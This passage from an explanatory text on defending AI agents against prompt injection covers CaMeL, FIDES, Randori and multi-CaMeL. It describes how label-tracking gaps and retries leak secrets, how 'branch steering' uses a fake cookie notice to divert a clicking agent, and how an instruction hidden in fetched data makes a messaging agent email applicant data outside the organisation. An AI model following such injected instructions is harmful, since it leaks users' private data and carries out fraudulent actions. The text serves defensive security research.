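The interpreter also has to track labels correctly, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's label tracking. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, so a program can reveal whether a bank balance exceeds some amount by leaving a variable unchanged, because the variable keeps its public label. CaMeL also reruns failed programs from outside the interpreter, so an attacker could learn one bit of a secret from each blocked attempt. Randori runs on an interpreter with computer-checked proofs that rule out the first kind of leak,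 and it applies the same label tracking to retries.

### Plans that depend on what the assistant reads

A program written in advance cannot react to surprises. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this caused most of the failures on harmless tasks. In some cases, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The program had no check for this, so it continued with the wrong data.

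But many tasks need only narrow plans. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether one sequence of tool calls would work whatever the tools returned. Going by their percentages, it would for 77 of the 97 tasks, 51 of which need a quarantined model to read or summarise something along the way. The other 20 are mostly banking and messaging tasks, and in many of them the user asks the agent to read something and do what it says. The share may differ in real use, since the benchmark's designers chose the tasks.

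A plan can also contain branches. FIDES lets its planning model see a quarantined model's answer if the answer is yes or no, or an item from a short list. To add a meeting that someone proposes by email, the planning model needs only a yes-or-no answer about whether the email contains a proposal. A quarantined model can then extract the date and time for the calendar. The email's author controls one bit of the planning model's input, which is too little to hold an instruction.

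Maria's morning mail could work the same way. For each message, a quarantined model would choose between "asks about a date", "asks for something else" and "needs no reply". For the first category, the program would look up the date and reply to the sender with "free" or "busy". The stranger would get his answer about Thursday, and nothing he wrote could add a step that forwards the invoices. He could still get a message into the wrong category, and Maria would have to handle the "something else" requests herself.

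Broader tasks need much larger plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The agents' programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo. Strong commercial models kept at most 57% of their usual performance on these tasks.

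Branches also let outsiders influence which steps of the plan the agent follows. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site without departing from the plan. It is hard to write a policy for clicks because the same call could close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

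### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the data, which contained a hidden instruction to email it to an outside address. The coordinating agent treated the data as untrusted but pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, planned the extra email and sent it.

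Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, gives each request between agents separate fields for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any request whose instruction field depends on a tool's output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

Two older models account for most of the 12.9%. Without any of these defences, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. The attacks did not adapt to the defence, so these low rates do not show that recent models are safe without separation. The extension's advantage is that its protection does not depend on how the attack is worded, provided the interpreter tracks the labels correctly.

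### Which refusals code can enforce

A policy on a tool call works as a refusal that the requester cannot argue with. If a company forbids its assistant to send invoices to outsiders, the interpreter checks the recipient against the list of permitted readers and denies the call if the recipient is not on it. Both the decision and its delivery are out-of-band, as with the bank's transfer limit, provided that outsiders cannot change the labels or the list.

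A refused tool call can leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that an outsider who sees the refused call with its arguments can learn about the private notes whenever the quarantined model's answer depends on those notes. In the same example, showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. Error messages visible to outsiders should therefore leave out the arguments.

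CaMeL's policies can block a call but cannot require one, so they do not prevent suppression. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program before it runs, using rules about the order of events. One rule for a security team states that if the agent opens an incident ticket, it must later resolve it or pass it on:

> always (open ticket → eventually (resolve or escalate))

The checker caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote, including one that never isolated a compromised computer. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one of them, but the researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL cannot express. The checker can confirm that a plan contains a step, but not that the step will succeed.

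None of these designs can determine whether a text is harmful. When the chemical supplier's customer asks how to make a poison gas, the request comes from the user, whom these designs treat as trusted, and the answer requires no tool call. A label records who wrote a text and who may read it, not what it means. Garby and colleagues ran into the same limit in the two attacks that succeeded against Randori. The user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent request. The agent would have had to judge the text to refuse that payment but allow an honest one.

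The supplier can still use code to make sure that a judgement takes place, by withholding every answer until its checking model returns ALLOW.
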